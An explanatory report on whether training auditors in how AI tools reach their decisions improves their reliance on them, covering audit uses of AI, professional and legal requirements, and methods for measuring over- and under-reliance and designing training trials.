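# Training auditors to understand how AI reaches its decisions, and its effect on their reliance

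## AI advice in auditing and what appropriate reliance means

Auditors examine an organisation's accounts or internal workings and report on whether other people can depend on them. External auditors work for an independent firm and give an opinion, mainly for shareholders, on whether a company's financial statements are free of material misstatement, meaning error or fraud large enough to change a reader's decisions. Their opinion offers reasonable assurance, not certainty. Internal auditors work for the organisation, as employees or contractors, and report to its board or audit committee on how well it manages its risks. Besides the accounts, they examine areas such as purchasing, data security and the organisation's own AI systems.

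Both groups now use AI tools that supply figures, warnings or text. Audit firms and regulators want them to understand how these tools reach their results, because they expect an auditor who understands a tool to know when to believe it. Most of the experiments relevant to whether training achieves this tested people who were not auditors.

### Three uses of AI in audit work

Many figures in a set of accounts are estimates. An insurer, for example, has to set aside a reserve for claims from events that have already happened, before anyone knows their final cost. An auditor can use a machine learning model to project that cost from past claims, compare the projection with management's figure, and ask for an explanation if the two are far apart. Companies use such models too. O'Bannon (2026) reported in *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance* that AI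 has moved into the estimates and judgments that external auditors review. An auditor may therefore be using one AI tool to check a number that came from another.

AI also flags unusual transactions. A large company may post millions of journal entries, the individual records that make up its books, in a year. Software scores each entry for how unusual it looks (an entry posted at midnight, a rare pairing of accounts), and the auditor investigates the highest scores. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, describes a related hypothetical tool for sales contracts. A large language model (LLM), a system that generates text from statistical patterns in language, extracts clauses from every contract. Some clauses are automatically warning signs, such as a refund term or a contract length above a set limit. Others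 need evaluation, for instance to decide whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time. A separate component turns the signs into a risk score, and every contract above a threshold goes into the auditor's sample. The auditor can see which signs each contract showed but does not check the sorting contract by contract. A false alarm from such a tool wastes some time, but a risky contract that scores too low is worse because nobody has a reason to open it.

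Auditors also use language models to summarise documents, write memos and look up what a standard requires. In 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, polled the audience at a conference session on auditing standards, and research on audit and accounting questions was the most widespread use by a substantial margin. *Accounting Research & AI* (AICPA, 2026), which reports the poll, also warns of over-reliance and of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The FRC sorts the faults of language model output into fabrications, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. Omissions are probably the hardest to catch, since nothing in a fluent summary shows that something has been left out. In the FRC's example of a tool that summarises board minutes, the auditor still has to read the minutes. The hypothetical firm in that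 example doubts that current models are consistent enough for auditors to skip that step.

### What it means to rely on a tool well

Researchers have used several of the following terms loosely, so each needs one fixed meaning.

| Term | Meaning | Audit example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision logic | How a system turns inputs into an output: the data it uses, the method it applies and the assumptions that drive the result | A reserve model takes ten years of claim payments, fits a pattern to them and assumes that future claims will settle at the same speed |
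| Mental model | A person's working picture of what the tool does, what it uses and when it fails | An auditor believes that the reserve model draws on individual claim files, when it uses only payment totals |
| Trust | A person's attitude towards the tool, usually measured by questionnaire | An auditor rates the model six out of seven for dependability |
| Reliance | What a person does with AI advice: accepting it, giving it weight or setting it aside | An auditor's own estimate is £40 million and the model's is £46 million; the auditor settles on £43 million |
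| Appropriate reliance | Accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong | An auditor uses the model's figure for motor claims, where it is sound, and drops it for injury claims after a change in the law has made it wrong |
| Over-reliance | Accepting AI output that is wrong | An auditor keeps the model's figure for injury claims as well |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting AI output that is right | An auditor dismisses a flag on a journal entry that was in fact fraudulent |
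| Discrimination | The ability to tell right AI outputs from wrong ones | An auditor looks at two flagged entries and picks out the false alarm |
| Algorithm aversion | Giving advice less weight because it comes from a computer and not a person | An auditor moves further towards an actuary's figure than towards the same figure from software |
| Professional scepticism | The auditor's duty to keep a questioning mind and assess evidence critically | An auditor asks what evidence would contradict the model's figure, and looks for it |
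| AI literacy | General knowledge of how AI works, what it can and cannot do, and how to use it | An auditor knows that an LLM can cite a standard that does not exist |

People most often confuse trust with reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, published from 2018 onwards, that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. They conclude that trust scores do not show whether people rely appropriately. A person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it but have to use it anyway. Good results can also mislead, because someone who accepts everything a very accurate system advises will score well without judging any of the cases. Of the 22 studies, 20 recruited novices, so the review is a better guide to concepts than to how experienced auditors behave.

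A fall in over-reliance or under-reliance is also hard to interpret alone, because reducing one can increase the other. Suppose a tool gives 100 answers and 90 are right. An auditor who accepts all of them over-relies ten times and never under-relies. After a warning about AI errors, the same auditor rejects 20 answers at random. On average, 18 of those will be right and two wrong. Over-reliance then falls from ten cases to eight and under-reliance rises from none to 18, but the auditor is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Professional scepticism requires critical assessment of the evidence, so a general reluctance to accept the tool's answers does not qualify.

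### From instruction to audit quality

The case for training depends on four steps, each of which can fail. Instruction must improve the auditor's mental model of the tool, that improvement must bring the auditor's trust into line with what the tool can do, the auditor must rely on the tool according to that trust, and better reliance must make a better audit.

Instruction may not change an auditor's mental model of a particular tool. An auditor can learn that LLMs fabricate sources, pass a quiz on it, and still not know which clauses the firm's own contract tool tends to miss. An accurate mental model may have little effect on trust, which can also depend on the fluency of the text, the firm's approval of the tool, or one bad experience with it. Trust may not match reliance, for the reasons Raees and Papangelis give. A tight deadline could easily make an auditor accept output that they would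 call doubtful on a questionnaire.

The link from reliance to audit quality is the easiest to overlook. The FRC describes a tool that checks whether contracts contain leases and, if they do, summarises those sections. An auditor who mistakes the output for a summary of the whole contract may do no further work on its other obligations, which would make the audit worse even though the output was correct.

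Experiments suggest that these failures are common. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. The interventions varied and the participants were mostly novices, so the tally is weak evidence about any one type of audit training. It does show that helping people to understand AI can make their reliance less appropriate.

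The kind of help people received also matters. An explanation comes with an individual output and gives reasons for it, such as the warning signs behind a contract's risk score. Accuracy figures show how often the tool has been right, overall or on a certain type of case. Training is instruction or practice that takes place before the work, and auditors have to remember it until they need it. A training course may teach auditors to read explanations or accuracy figures, but an experiment that only displayed an explanation on screen did not train anyone, so its result is not evidence for or against a course.

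### What professional bodies and the law ask auditors to understand

In the United States, the AICPA sets the standards for auditing private companies, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator, sets them for auditing companies listed on US markets.

In October 2026 the AICPA issued *AI Considerations for Financial Statement Auditors*, a practice aid that helps auditors apply existing standards and creates no new requirements. Its two sections cover a client's use of AI in financial reporting and the audit firm's own AI tools. According to Umesh (2026), in *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors*, the partner in charge of an audit should understand the AI tools the team uses, confirm that the firm has approved them and ensure that staff use them appropriately. The aid also covers how the accuracy, completeness, diversity and relevance of data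 affect a system's reliability. The AICPA plans to add questions and answers on using AI in audits, as Bacudo (2026) reported in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, so a course based on the October text will need updating.

The binding standards underlying the aid do not mention AI, but they apply to it. Svetlana Gadzhieva, in a 2026 article for CalCPA, the California accountants' society, reads the AICPA's standard on audit evidence as requiring auditors to know whether a tool applies exact calculations or a probabilistic model. Auditors can meet that requirement with a modest understanding of how the tool reaches its decisions. The documentation standard requires more in practice. The working papers must show an experienced auditor with no connection to the engagement what the AI procedure was and how the team evaluated its output, so a note that the team "used an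 AI tool" is not enough.

Amendments to two PCAOB standards for audits of listed companies now apply in full to calendar-year 2026 audits. AS 1105, on audit evidence, requires auditors to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information that they obtain or process with technology-based tools. AS 2301, on responses to risk, requires them to investigate the items that a technology-assisted analysis flags. The amendments concern data analysis in general, and the PCAOB expressly did not aim them at AI, but its inspectors have still faulted firms over their use of AI. According to CalCPA, recent deficiencies are concentrated in journal-entry testing, where firms used AI to detect anomalies without documenting how they had calibrated the algorithm, what data it used or how they had handled false positives. Missing documentation of this kind counts as a deficiency even if the output was correct.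 An auditor can therefore comply with the standards without relying on AI appropriately, or rely on it appropriately without complying.

Christina Ho, then a PCAOB board member, said in November 2025 that the board had fallen behind on technology and that firms needed clear principles for responsible AI use (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). The board has since set up a process for firms to consult it (Hagy, *PCAOB sets up firm consultation process*, 2026). Its new quality control standard for firms, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*, 2026).

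The UK guidance goes furthest into what staff should learn. The FRC published it on 30 March 2026 for the central technical teams that build or adapt generative AI tools within audit firms, and worded most of it as things a firm "may" do. On training, the FRC suggests that firms teach:

- when to use a tool, and the situations in which testing showed that it performs badly
- how to write the instructions it receives, where staff write their own
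- how to review its output, including known faults such as sounding confident when wrong
- what automation bias is and how to avoid it
- what the output covers, and what work the firm's methodology expects the auditor to do next.

Firms can include only so much decision logic in such a course, because they usually buy LLMs from outside suppliers and often cannot obtain the training data or the details of a component's internal workings. The FRC says that testing the outputs should then carry more weight. Realistically, training would therefore focus more on the tool's workflow, inputs and observed failures.

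The FRC's guidance also accepts that a less extensive review of a tool's output may be appropriate where the tool tests well and staff know how to use it. This makes it more important to judge training correctly, because if a course has not changed what auditors accept and reject, the firm has reduced its review by relying on a safeguard that does not work. The FRC prescribes no test that would reveal this. Its announcement of the guidance, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), confirms that firms and Responsible Individuals, the people authorised to sign audit reports, remain accountable for audit quality.

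The explanatory material of ISA 220 (Revised), the international standard on managing the quality of an audit, also defines automation bias, as a tendency to favour the output of automated systems even when human reasoning or contradictory information casts doubt on it. In countries that use international auditing standards, ISA 220 (Revised) applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2022. The international ethics code for accountants contains the same definition and lists training in how to identify bias among the possible remedies. Since December 2024 the code has also required accountants to determine whether a technology's output is appropriate for their intended purpose. One factor they should weigh is whether they, or an expert they can consult, can understand and explain the technology. The code binds accountants in business as well as those in audit firms, so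 it covers internal auditors who belong to a professional body that has adopted it.

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on organisations according to their role. Damen, Wiersma and colleagues explain in *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits* that a provider develops an AI system or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer uses one under its authority. An audit firm is a deployer if it buys a tool, and also a provider if it builds its own. Article 4 of the Act as adopted in 2024 requires both to take measures, as far as they can, to give staff who work with AI a sufficient level of AI literacy. This duty, which began in February 2025, takes account of the person's background and the context of use, but it does not set a curriculum or require knowledge of a particular tool's decision logic.

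The Act sets stricter duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, providers must give deployers information about the system's capabilities and limitations that people without specialist AI knowledge can understand. Under Article 14, they must design the system so that human overseers can interpret its output, intervene and stay aware of automation bias. Deployers must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use but does not list audit procedures. These duties therefore do not normally apply to an external auditor's journal-entry tool, but a bank's internal auditor will encounter them when examining the bank's lending model. Under the 2024 text, most high-risk duties were to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them and to soften the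 literacy duty, so a firm should check the version in force before citing any of these duties in a training policy.

Damen and colleagues also report the criticism that the Act ensures a human is involved but does not define how to make that person's oversight effective or competent. This criticism applies equally to the professional guidance.

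## How to measure whether training improved reliance

To find out whether a course worked, an audit firm has to observe how auditors use AI outputs that the firm already knows to be right or wrong. It has to score how often they accept wrong outputs (over-reliance) separately from how often they reject right ones (under-reliance), because a combined score can improve when auditors simply accept more of everything. Many researchers don't measure both. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance.

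### Four rates for yes-or-no decisions

Suppose an auditor must decide whether each of 40 contracts contains a lease. For each contract, the auditor answers alone, then sees a tool's answer, then gives a final answer. The tool is right on 30 contracts and wrong on ten. The auditor's final answer matches the tool's on 24 of the 30 and on six of the ten.

| Measure | Formula | Lease example |
|---|---|---|
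| Over-reliance rate | Wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |
| Under-reliance rate | Right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs | 6 ÷ 30 = 20% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Cases switched to the AI's answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right | 6 ÷ 12 = 50% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Cases where the person kept their own answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% |

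Over-reliance and under-reliance rates are easy to collect because they need only final answers, but they don't show whether the advice changed those answers. An auditor who gives the same wrong answer as the tool may have held it before seeing the advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, counted participants as over-relying when both they and the AI's suggestion were wrong. By that definition, even the control group, which saw no AI suggestions, had an over-reliance rate. The groups that saw suggestions had higher rates, so the advice did mislead people, but only the difference between their rates and the control group's measures how much.

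RAIR and RSR avoid this problem because they use the auditor's first answer. *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues, 2023) explains that RAIR covers the cases where the person needed the AI's help, and RSR the cases where the person could correct the AI. In the lease example, the auditor was initially wrong about 12 of the contracts that the tool got right, and switched to the tool's answer on six. The auditor was initially right about five of the contracts that the tool got wrong, and kept the right answer on four. So only one of the six accepted errors came from the tool. The auditor had already made the other five independently, and a course on leases would probably reduce those more than a course on AI would.

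Training can also change which cases count toward these two rates. If a course improves auditors' own first answers, they need the tool in fewer cases, and those cases are probably harder. RAIR could then fall even though the auditors had become better at the job. A firm should therefore report the accuracy of first and final answers alongside RAIR and RSR.

Published rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help, and the AI misled them on 1.7% of the questions they had first answered correctly. That 1.7% is a share of all those questions, including any that the AI also got right and so could not have misled them on. If the AI was right on most of them, the share of its wrong answers that the teams adopted would be much higher.

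When a tool flags transactions, the absence of a flag is also an output, so the test set has to include some journal entries that the tool should have flagged but didn't. A test with only flagged entries shows whether auditors dismiss false alarms, but it cannot show whether they would question the tool when it misses a fraudulent entry.

Summaries and memos written by a language model are harder to score because one document can be right in most places and wrong in a few. A workable method is to score each statement separately. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe their own test of AI skills. In some of its tasks, candidates check a text that mixes true and unsupported statements, and the scorer counts how many unsupported statements they corrected and how many true ones they changed needlessly. Scoring omissions requires a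 separate checklist of what the summary should have contained.

### Weight of advice for numerical estimates

An auditor who compares a reserve with a model's projection rarely accepts or rejects the model's figure outright. Weight of advice measures how far the auditor moved towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

An auditor who raises an estimate from £40 million to £43 million after seeing the model's estimate of £46 million has a weight of 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the auditor ignored the advice, and 1 means the auditor adopted it completely.

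*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of the formula. The weight is negative when people move away from the advice and above 1 when they overshoot it. Researchers often clip such values to 0 or 1, which can hide how strongly people reacted. The formula divides by zero when the first estimate equals the advice, and its result is unstable when the two are close. An auditor who starts at £45.9 million, sees £46 million and settles on £45.4 million gets a weight of −5, which would outweigh the ordinary values in an average. A firm should decide before the trial how to treat such cases and report how many there were.

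Weight of advice measures how much auditors rely on the tool, but not whether that reliance is appropriate. To measure that, the firm has to compare the average weight auditors gave to sound figures with the average weight they gave to faulty ones. If a course raises both by the same amount, auditors rely on the tool more but are no more selective. The test cases should come from past years for which the final cost of claims is now known, since nobody knows the true value of this year's reserve.

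### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Acceptance rates mix discrimination with a general readiness to accept. Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists developed for studying perception, separates them. It assumes that each output gives the auditor some impression of being right, and that the auditor accepts it if the impression is strong enough. Right outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two sets overlap. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages:

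d′ = z(acceptance of right outputs) − z(acceptance of wrong outputs)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Someone who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of 0, whether they accept nearly everything or nearly nothing. A second figure, the response bias c, describes the general readiness to accept:

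c = −½ × [z(acceptance of right outputs) + z(acceptance of wrong outputs)]

A negative c means that the person tends to accept, and a positive c that they tend to reject.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied these formulas to ten datasets from studies published between 2019 and 2024. The 1,229 participants ranged from dermatologists to online workers, and the AI systems from simple statistical models to ChatGPT 3.5. When participants' own judgement differed from the AI's, they adopted right advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. Those averages give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a clearly positive c. Most of the 80% came from a habit of keeping one's own answer rather than from telling right advice from wrong, and that habit also made people turn down two thirds of the right advice they needed.

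Berger and colleagues counted only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. In a yes-or-no task, the acceptance rates on those cases are RAIR for right outputs and 1 − RSR for wrong ones. Other researchers calculate d′ from all outputs. In the lease example, d′ is 0.84 on the disagreements and 0.59 on all outputs, so a firm has to choose one version and use it throughout. The comparison below uses all outputs.

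### Two programmes with the same score

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Before training, a firm's auditors accept 75% of a tool's right outputs and 50% of its wrong ones. The firm tries two programmes, A and B, on comparable groups. Auditors handle an output correctly if they accept a right one or reject a wrong one.

| | Before training | After programme A | After programme B |
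|---|---|---|---|
| Accept right outputs | 75% | 90% | 85% |
| Accept wrong outputs | 50% | 73% | 30% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.56 |
| Response bias, c | −0.34 | −0.95 | −0.26 |
| Handled correctly if the tool is right 90% of the time | 72.5% | 83.7% | 83.5% |
| Handled correctly if the tool is right 50% of the time | 62.5% | 58.5% | 77.5% |

For programme A, d′ after training is z(90%) − z(73%) = 1.28 − 0.61 = 0.67, the same as before training. Its auditors only became more willing to accept. For programme B, d′ after training is z(85%) − z(30%) = 1.04 + 0.52 = 1.56, and response bias changed little.

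Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs and is right 90% of the time. After programme A, auditors accept 810 of the 900 right outputs and reject 27 of the 100 wrong ones, so they handle 837 correctly. After programme B, they accept 765 and reject 70, so they handle 835 correctly. The totals are almost the same, but auditors accept 73 wrong outputs after programme A and 30 after programme B. They also reject 45 more right outputs after programme B. A needless rejection usually creates some extra work, while an accepted error can end up supporting the audit opinion, so most firms should prefer B. A firm that compared only the totals would judge the programmes equally good and buy the cheaper one.

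If the tool is right only half the time, programme A lowers the share of outputs that auditors handle correctly from 62.5% before training to 58.5%, while programme B raises it to 77.5%. Programme A lowers the total because a general readiness to accept outputs helps only when the tool is accurate. A tool that is right 90% of the time overall may be right only half the time on one type of case, such as injury claims after a change in the law. Programme A would make auditors' decisions on those cases worse, and the overall figure would not show it. The total's bias in favour of programme A also grows as tools become more accurate. At 95% accuracy, auditors would handle 87% of outputs correctly after programme A and 84% after programme B.

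In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) observed a pattern like programme A's, although they changed what people saw on screen instead of training them. The 240 online participants had some experience with used cars, but none were professional dealers. They received advice from GPT-5.1 and judged whether asking prices were reasonable. The advice was right in 75% of the selected cases. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with an explanation for each.

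The group with the fuller display followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Its overall accuracy was still higher (66.9% against 61.8%) because most of the advice was right. It was only slightly better at telling right advice from wrong (a d′ of about 0.38 against 0.31). If the AI had been right half the time, both groups would have scored about 56%.

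### Designing a sound trial

A firm should assign auditors to the course at random. Volunteers may do better than everyone else because they were already more interested in the tool or more careful. The firm should also give the control group a lesson of equal length. Otherwise an improvement may come from the break in routine, or from the hint that someone will soon check how auditors use AI. Using a control lesson on an unrelated audit topic tests whether the course is better than no AI training, while using a general lesson on AI tests whether teaching the particular tool's decision logic adds anything.

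During the test, both groups should work with the same tool, explanations and accuracy figures. If only the trained group saw accuracy figures, nobody could tell whether the course or the figures made the difference. Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, so the firm should record the outputs once and show everyone the same ones. Mishra and colleagues did this, and they also registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Registering them in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever of the many reliance measures looks best.

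The trial in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) is a useful model for testing busy professionals. In 2024, the researchers taught 32 US government intelligence analysts to tell real photographs from images made with generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. The analysts judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute lesson and judged another 40. Half saw image set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the others saw the sets in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets would not be mistaken for an effect of training.

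Accuracy rose nine percentage points, from 72% to 81%, though with so few analysts the plausible range for the gain was about three to 15 points. Kamali and colleagues scored real and generated images separately, and most of the gain came from real ones. Separate scores matter because several earlier courses had made people better at catching fakes but worse at recognising genuine pictures, which suggests the courses had partly taught people to be suspicious. They also repeated the analysis without the test images that had appeared in the lesson. Every analyst took the lesson, so practice on the first 40 images may explain part of the improvement, and an audit firm should close this gap in its own design. The task also differs from using AI advice because no tool offered the analysts an answer.

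To test reliance, the firm needs to plant errors among the tool's correct outputs. These should resemble the tool's real errors, including the subtle ones, and occur about as often as in real work. If a third of the outputs are wrong when auditors are used to one in ten, they will grow suspicious, and the trial will measure how they treat a bad tool. But a realistic rate leaves few errors to score, since a set of 40 cases with a 10% error rate contains only four.

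With so few errors, an auditor may easily accept none of them, and d′ then can't be calculated because z(0%) is infinite. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction, which adds one half to the number accepted and one to the number of cases. An auditor who accepts 27 of 36 right outputs and none of four wrong ones then has rates of 27.5 ÷ 37 = 74% and 0.5 ÷ 5 = 10%, and a d′ of about 1.9. If the auditor had accepted one wrong output, d′ would be about 1.2, a drop nearly as large as programme B's entire effect. Forty cases can therefore contribute to a group average, but they are far too few to certify an individual auditor.

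Auditors should record a first answer before they see the tool's, as participants did in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. However, people who have committed to an answer may defend it, and auditors often see the tool's output first in their daily work. A firm could add some cases where the advice appears at once and check whether the two groups of auditors differ in the same direction on those cases.

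Another method is to give people the same cases twice. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of cases, the experts abandoned a correct estimate after seeing wrong AI advice. The two-week gap makes people less likely to remember their first estimates, but a second session takes more of their time.

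A firm should test auditors straight after the lesson and again with new cases a few months later. It should treat the later result as the main one, because auditors may attend a course months before they need it, and the effect may have faded by then. Kamali and colleagues cite a 2020 evaluation of Facebook's tips for spotting false news, in which Americans became 26.5% better at telling true news from false, but the improvement did not last.

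The firm should retest auditors whenever the supplier changes the tool. Peh and colleagues treat a new model as changing the test, because it may no longer make the errors the test depended on. The firm should first run the updated tool on its test cases to see which outputs are now wrong, and then retest the auditors. Those who learned the old version's weaknesses may look for faults that no longer exist and miss new ones.

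*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalyses five public studies, none of them about auditing, with 1,074 participants in total. In a chess task, the researchers lowered the quality of the AI's advice partway through. Players' performance dropped sharply and then only partly recovered, although the recovery period lasted just ten trials.

### How many auditors a trial needs

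A trial with too few participants can miss a real effect. To plan for this, statisticians calculate the trial's power, the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. They express the size as d, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. This is a different measure from d′. If auditors' d′ scores had a standard deviation of 0.6, a course that raised the average d′ by 0.15 would have an effect of d = 0.25.

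For two groups of equal size, with 80% power and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of people needed in each group is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For d = 0.25, the formula gives 15.7 ÷ 0.0625, or about 250 people per group and 500 in all. For d = 0.5, it gives 63 per group, because doubling the effect size divides the number by four.

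If the firm needs about 250 auditors per group to complete a delayed retest, and a fifth drop out before it, the firm has to start with about 313 per group. It needs more if it assigns whole offices to a course instead of individuals, since colleagues tend to resemble one another. Testing auditors before training as well, and adjusting for that score, reduces the number needed. If scores before and after training correlate at 0.5, the requirement falls from about 250 to 190 per group.

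Mishra and colleagues calculated that, with 60 people in each of four groups, a comparison between two groups had 80% power only for differences in accuracy of at least 5.9 percentage points, about half a standard deviation. They treated smaller differences as inconclusive rather than as proof of no effect. The same caution applies to small training trials, such as Puppart and Aru's 2025 test of an AI literacy lesson for school students who used ChatGPT.

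Only a large firm could put 500 auditors through a trial. Smaller firms could pool their results if they use the same tool, lesson and test cases. A firm that can spare only 40 people can still learn from a pilot whether the cases are too easy and whether auditors understand the instructions. It should report the range of effects consistent with its data, because with so few people that range will usually include both a worthwhile improvement and no improvement.

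### Why simpler measures are not enough

Most firms already have attendance records and quiz scores. Attendance shows only that auditors were present, and quizzes test what they remember rather than whether they would catch an error in their own work. Peh and colleagues cite a 2024 review that found 16 scales for measuring AI literacy, only three of which tested performance. More detailed methods, such as asking auditors to predict where the tool will fail, can reveal how they think the tool works, but not whether they act on that understanding.

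Better self-knowledge does not guarantee better decisions either. In one of the studies Liu reanalysed, a tutorial on logical reasoning made participants judge their own ability more accurately, but they performed no better when the AI's advice was wrong.

Trust ratings are also a poor substitute for watching what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how far they relied on an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would not have been enough, because how often people follow advice does not measure whether they follow it when it is right.

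Counting how often auditors accept or use the tool's outputs has the same problem. Software can log this figure automatically, and managers may read it as a sign of successful adoption. But with the tool that is right 90% of the time, programme A raises acceptance from 72.5% to 88.3% of all outputs without improving discrimination. A fall in acceptance is equally ambiguous. In a task about art, Liu found that the people who did best when the advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was correct, which would be expected if some of them were simply rejecting more advice. A fall can also accompany an improvement. With the tool that is right half the time, programme B lowers acceptance from 62.5% to 57.5%, and auditors handle 15 more outputs in every hundred correctly.

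## Why auditors rely on AI too little or too much

Auditors may ignore a sound estimate from an AI tool because they don't understand how the tool produced it. They may also understand the tool well and still ignore the estimate because it came from a computer, because a colleague set the tool up, or because the partner seems to prefer the client's number. Teaching auditors how the tool reaches its decisions directly addresses only the lack of understanding, so a firm should find out why its auditors misjudge a tool before choosing how to train them.

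### Finding the cause

A firm can also use the cases it prepares for measuring reliance to find out why auditors rely on AI too little or too much. It gives similar groups of auditors the same case, with one detail changed between groups, and compares their decisions.

| What the firm changes or asks | Result to look for | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Say that the same figure came from a human specialist or from the tool | Auditors give the human's figure more weight | Algorithm aversion |
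| Ask which data and assumptions produced the figure | Auditors who cannot answer make worse decisions than those who can | A poor mental model |
| Call the tool "learning" or "advanced" in one version only | Reliance changes although the output is the same | Beliefs based on a label |
| Ask afterwards what looked wrong | Auditors name the warning but did not act on it | Too little time, support or sense of responsibility |
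| Let one group choose an input to the tool | That group follows up more warnings | A lack of ownership |
| Vary what the partner in the case seems to want | Decisions move towards the partner's view | Supervisor pressure |

A firm too small for such comparisons can instead interview auditors about recent decisions, but the auditors may not know or admit that a partner's wishes influenced them.

Li's review, *Behavioral challenges to professional skepticism in auditors' data analytics journey*, covers five sources of difficulty: auditors' attitudes, the data, the anomalies that tools flag, auditors' mindsets and the social setting. Teaching auditors the logic of one tool is unlikely to address all five.

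In most of the experiments below, relying too little on the tool meant accepting more of what the client's management said, so under-reliance was the less sceptical choice, even though it can look like caution. Three of the studies predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and their tools existed only as descriptions and printed results. These studies are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does today.

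### Identical evidence from a person and from AI

*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tested whether auditors discount evidence because it comes from AI. The 170 participants were audit seniors at the Big Four, the four largest accounting networks, with about four years' experience. Only 4% had worked with an AI system on an audit.

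In the case, a bank had made an allowance for loans that borrowers might not repay. The audit firm's own evidence suggested that the allowance was too small and that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. The bank and the firm disagreed about the value of the property securing the loans. Some participants read that the firm's human valuation specialists had produced the evidence, while others read that an AI system called Amadeus had produced it. The evidence was the same in both versions, as were the statements about its accuracy and the firm's approval.

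The researchers also varied how the bank had updated its property values. In one version, loan officers used their own judgement. In the other, management applied price indices uniformly, which looked more systematic but still left room for bias, because it had picked the two indices most favourable to the bank and left out a third. Participants then proposed a correction to the bank's figure. The working paper gives these averages:

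| Management's method | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers' judgement | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |
| Uniform use of price indices | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |

When management's method looked systematic, auditors proposed 71% of the $28 million correction if people had produced the evidence, but only 40% if AI had. When management relied on judgement, the difference between the two sources was small enough to be due to chance.

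Auditors had a higher opinion of management's evidence when its method was systematic, whichever source contradicted it. This higher opinion reduced their corrections only when the contradiction came from AI. Auditors also doubted the AI system's expertise more and expected its evidence to be less convincing to management, but the main result held when the researchers adjusted for these views.

The averages make the result look more secure than it is. Commerford and colleagues excluded 29 people who had misremembered the source of the evidence or management's method, 21 of them from the AI groups. With everyone included, it was no longer clear that management's method changed the effect of the source. The researchers also treated a larger correction as the better decision. That is reasonable when management's figure looks biased, as it did here, but they did not test what auditors do when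 the AI is wrong.

A lesson on decision logic alone probably would not remove this kind of aversion. Participants had already seen a summary of the methods behind both figures, and the firm's method was the same whether a person or AI had applied it. A lesson might help if it taught auditors to compare the methods (three indices against two) and pay less attention to who or what had used them. A firm could also ask auditors to assess both methods before telling them whether a person or AI produced the firm's figure. The researchers tested neither remedy. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) examined a different intervention, giving auditors a more specific explanation.

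### Beliefs about "learning" tools

Auditors also treat some AI tools differently from others. Ulla and Commerford (2023), in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, compared a learning algorithm, which adapts to new data, with a fixed one, which keeps the same rules. In 2021, they collected data from 100 auditors with an average of 7.5 years' experience.

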